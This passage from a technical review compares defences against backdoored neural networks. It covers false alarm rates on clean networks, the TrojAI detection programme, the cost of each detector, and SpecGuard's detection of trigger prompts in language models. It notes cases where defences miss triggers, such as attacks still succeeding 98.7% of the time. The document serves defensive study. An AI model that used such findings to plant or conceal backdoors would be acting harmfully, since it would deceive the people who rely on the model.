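| 5 | 78.0 | 87.9 | 61.2 | 82.2 |
| 20 | 84.3 | 98.7 | 55.5 | 80.1 |

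Much of the rise in attack success probably reflects triggers that work better at higher poisoning rates. But if an attack still succeeds 98.7% of the time, the defence is stopping almost none of the triggered inputs. Xie and colleagues had reported that, with BaDExpert, attack success averaged 5.1% on CIFAR-10 and was at most 4.9% on ImageNet. In the new ImageNet tests, BaDExpert stopped the warping trigger but missed others.

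The settings may explain part of this gap. BaDExpert depends on the step size used in retraining, and a step size that suits one network may not suit another. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings probably made several defences look worse than they are. Still, a defender who has no triggered inputs cannot tune a detector to catch them, so tests with default settings fairly represent ordinary use.

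Repeating an experiment can also change its result. In ten runs of the same patch attack, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half. A paper that reports one run per attack may therefore make a defence look better or worse than it usually is.

Limited testing may explain why such problems often go unnoticed. In the review, more than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and only about 20% on ImageNet. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, and about 5% reported running time.

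### Alarms on networks without a backdoor

Most networks that a defender checks will probably have no backdoor, and every alarm on those networks is false. Most of the papers in that review do not discuss how the defence affects such networks. In the benchmark, average accuracy with no attack was 20 percentage points lower with SCALE-UP than with BaDExpert. Some experiments failed, so the two averages may not cover exactly the same networks, but the gap suggests that SCALE-UP rejects many clean images.

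Hou and colleagues measured false alarms directly, on networks trained without any poisoned images. SCALE-UP flagged 31.4% of clean images on CIFAR-10 and 4.6% on TinyImageNet, while IBD-PSC flagged 1.3% and 0.05%. The images were again training images. Networks tend to be more confident on these than on new images, so the rates for live inputs may differ.

On CIFAR-10, false positive rates measured on backdoored networks were also a poor guide to the rates on clean networks. SCALE-UP flagged 31.4% of clean images when the network had no backdoor, compared with an average of 22.0% for single-target backdoors, while IBD-PSC's rate fell to 1.3% from 6.0%. IBD-PSC's lower rate makes sense because a network without a backdoor has no target class whose clean images get unusually stable predictions when the weights change.

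Tests of whole models have a similar problem. Khilar found that two clean language models exceeded the detection threshold, by 5% and 6%, only because they were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. The published false positive rate came entirely from models trained in one way. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes, the test flagged none of the six clean models and still detected every backdoored model in that run. For another model family, however, the threshold was based on a single clean model.

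### What TrojAI measured

Most of the text classifiers in Yan and colleagues' tests came from TrojAI, a US competition programme that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes its results. Research teams submitted detectors, and independent evaluators ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored networks. These networks included image classifiers, text classifiers, malware detectors and, later, large language models.

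In nearly all the rounds, detectors had to decide whether a whole network contained a backdoor. Some of the most successful detectors used trigger inversion, which searches for an input change that produces the attacker's result. Their best AUROCs were between 0.86 and 0.93 in the image-classification rounds, and 0.94 and 0.95 in the two rounds on text sentiment. These figures measure how well a detector ranks networks, so they cannot be compared with AUROCs for single inputs.

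Weaker triggers sometimes made detection much harder. Four detectors had perfect AUROCs on language models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, performance fell to roughly chance in the worst case, but on question-answering models, AUROC fell by a median of less than 0.05.

TrojAI turned to mitigation near the end of the programme, and some teams then rejected or corrected individual inputs. One method, PSMA, compares an input's activations with those of up to 300 reference images. A separate network learns from examples whether to reject the input or how to correct its activations. The evaluators scored such methods by fidelity:

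fidelity = (relative fall in attack success) × (share of clean accuracy kept)

For networks without a backdoor, the first factor in the fidelity score is 1. With rejection, 20% of attacks still succeeded, and clean accuracy was 84% in backdoored networks and 91% in clean ones. If attacks had always worked before rejection and clean accuracy had been close to 100%, fidelity was about 0.80 × 0.84 = 0.67 for backdoored networks and 0.91 for clean ones. The average is 0.79, which matches the published score. Correcting the activations worked better, with 7% of attacks succeeding and clean accuracy of 96% in backdoored networks and 98% in clean ones. Reese and colleagues report fidelity scores of both 0.94 and 0.97 for this version, and the same calculation supports 0.94.

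PSMA learned from 288 traffic-sign networks, half of them backdoored, with up to 20 triggered images for each. Most defenders lack such data, which gave PSMA an advantage. The triggers in those networks were patches, so the scores do not measure how PSMA would handle a warping or input-specific trigger.

False positives were a problem throughout TrojAI, partly because detectors can mistake shortcuts learned by clean networks for deliberate backdoors. Reese and colleagues conclude that reducing false positives often requires more complex algorithms, which may be too slow for systems that must respond immediately. They suggest using a fast check to reject suspicious inputs first and a more accurate method to examine them later. They also recommend filtering inputs during use as one of several protections, alongside checks on where data and models come from. TrojAI did not cover audio or speech,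 so it provides no evidence about detectors for either.

### What each check costs

The next table compares the number of runs and trusted inputs used by methods from the earlier experiments. The run counts include the original classification, and the trusted-input counts come from the designers' main tests. Many detectors also need clean inputs to set a threshold.

| Detector | Classifier runs per input | Preparation | Access | Trusted inputs |
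|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 11 to 101 | None | Confidences | A small clean set |
| SCALE-UP | 6 | None | Labels | Optional |
| TeCo | Up to 76 | None | Labels | None |
| NEO | Up to 401, plus pasting | None | Labels | Clean images to paste onto |
| STEP | 27 | Fit two one-class detectors | Labels | Clean recordings |
| ONION | 1, plus a language-model run for each word | None | Labels | Clean texts |
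| RAP | 2 | Adjust one word's embedding for each protected class | Weights | Clean texts from that class |
| Beatrix | 1 | Record normal activations | Activations | 30 per class |
| TED++ | 1 | Record normal activations | Activations | 5 per class |
| IBD-PSC | 6 | Scale five copies, no training | Weights | 100 |
| BaDExpert | 3 | Retrain two copies | Weights | 2,000 |
| Functional attribution | About 250 to 2,000 | Sample nearby weights | Weights | About 5,000 |

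Detectors that need fewer runs of the classifier usually need more access to it. STEP needs 26 altered queries for each recording, but it can protect a speech service that returns only labels. Beatrix needs no extra runs, but it has to read the classifier's activations, which such a service would not provide.

Le and colleagues liken input detection to a firewall and call it highly efficient compared with other kinds of defence. Their own method, TED++, is efficient in the number of classifier runs it needs, but not every detector in the table is efficient, as STRIP's running times in the forecasting tests show.

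Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest screening inputs with a faster detector first, which can reduce the time spent on functional attribution. If the first detector passed on only 5% of images, the average would fall from 120 milliseconds per image to 6, plus the time for the first check. But functional attribution would not run on triggers that the first detector misses, so the pair cannot catch more triggers than the first detector alone.

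Language-model services offer a way to avoid extra model runs altogether. Many use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes the next tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, use the share of accepted tokens to detect triggers. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the large and the draft model give to token x, the chance of acceptance is

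α = Σₓ min( p(x), q(x) )

Suppose the draft model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. On a clean prompt, the large model gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so α is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9. If a trigger changes the large model's probabilities to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, α falls to 0.2. The draft model must not have learned the same backdoor, since it would then predict the attacker's tokens too.

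The service already makes these decisions, so recording them requires no extra computation by either model. An ordinary classifier produces one label instead of a series of tokens and has no such record.

### Ordinary changes in data and live services

A detector in use also has to handle changes in clean inputs. Wen and colleagues measure how far a query's acceptance rate lies from the clean average, in standard deviations. If the average were 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a rate of 0.70 would be two standard deviations low. But if users began to ask for a different kind of text, on which the two models normally agree 70% of the time, ordinary queries would look suspicious. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the clean average regularly. However, recent traffic may include triggered queries, which the detector could come to treat as normal.

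In TrojAI, PSMA's correction method performed worse when its trusted reference images came from a different domain than the task. Attack success rose from 17.8% to 29.0%, and accuracy on clean inputs to backdoored networks fell from 97.2% to 90.2%. The incoming images stayed the same, so this test does not show how changing them would affect the method.

None of these studies reports results from a detector running in a live service. Wen and colleagues designed their method for such services but tested it on standard collections of prompts. Reese and colleagues recommend filtering inputs during use but do not describe a system that does so. The studies therefore provide no false alarm rate for daily operation and no documented case in which one of these detectors stopped a real attack.
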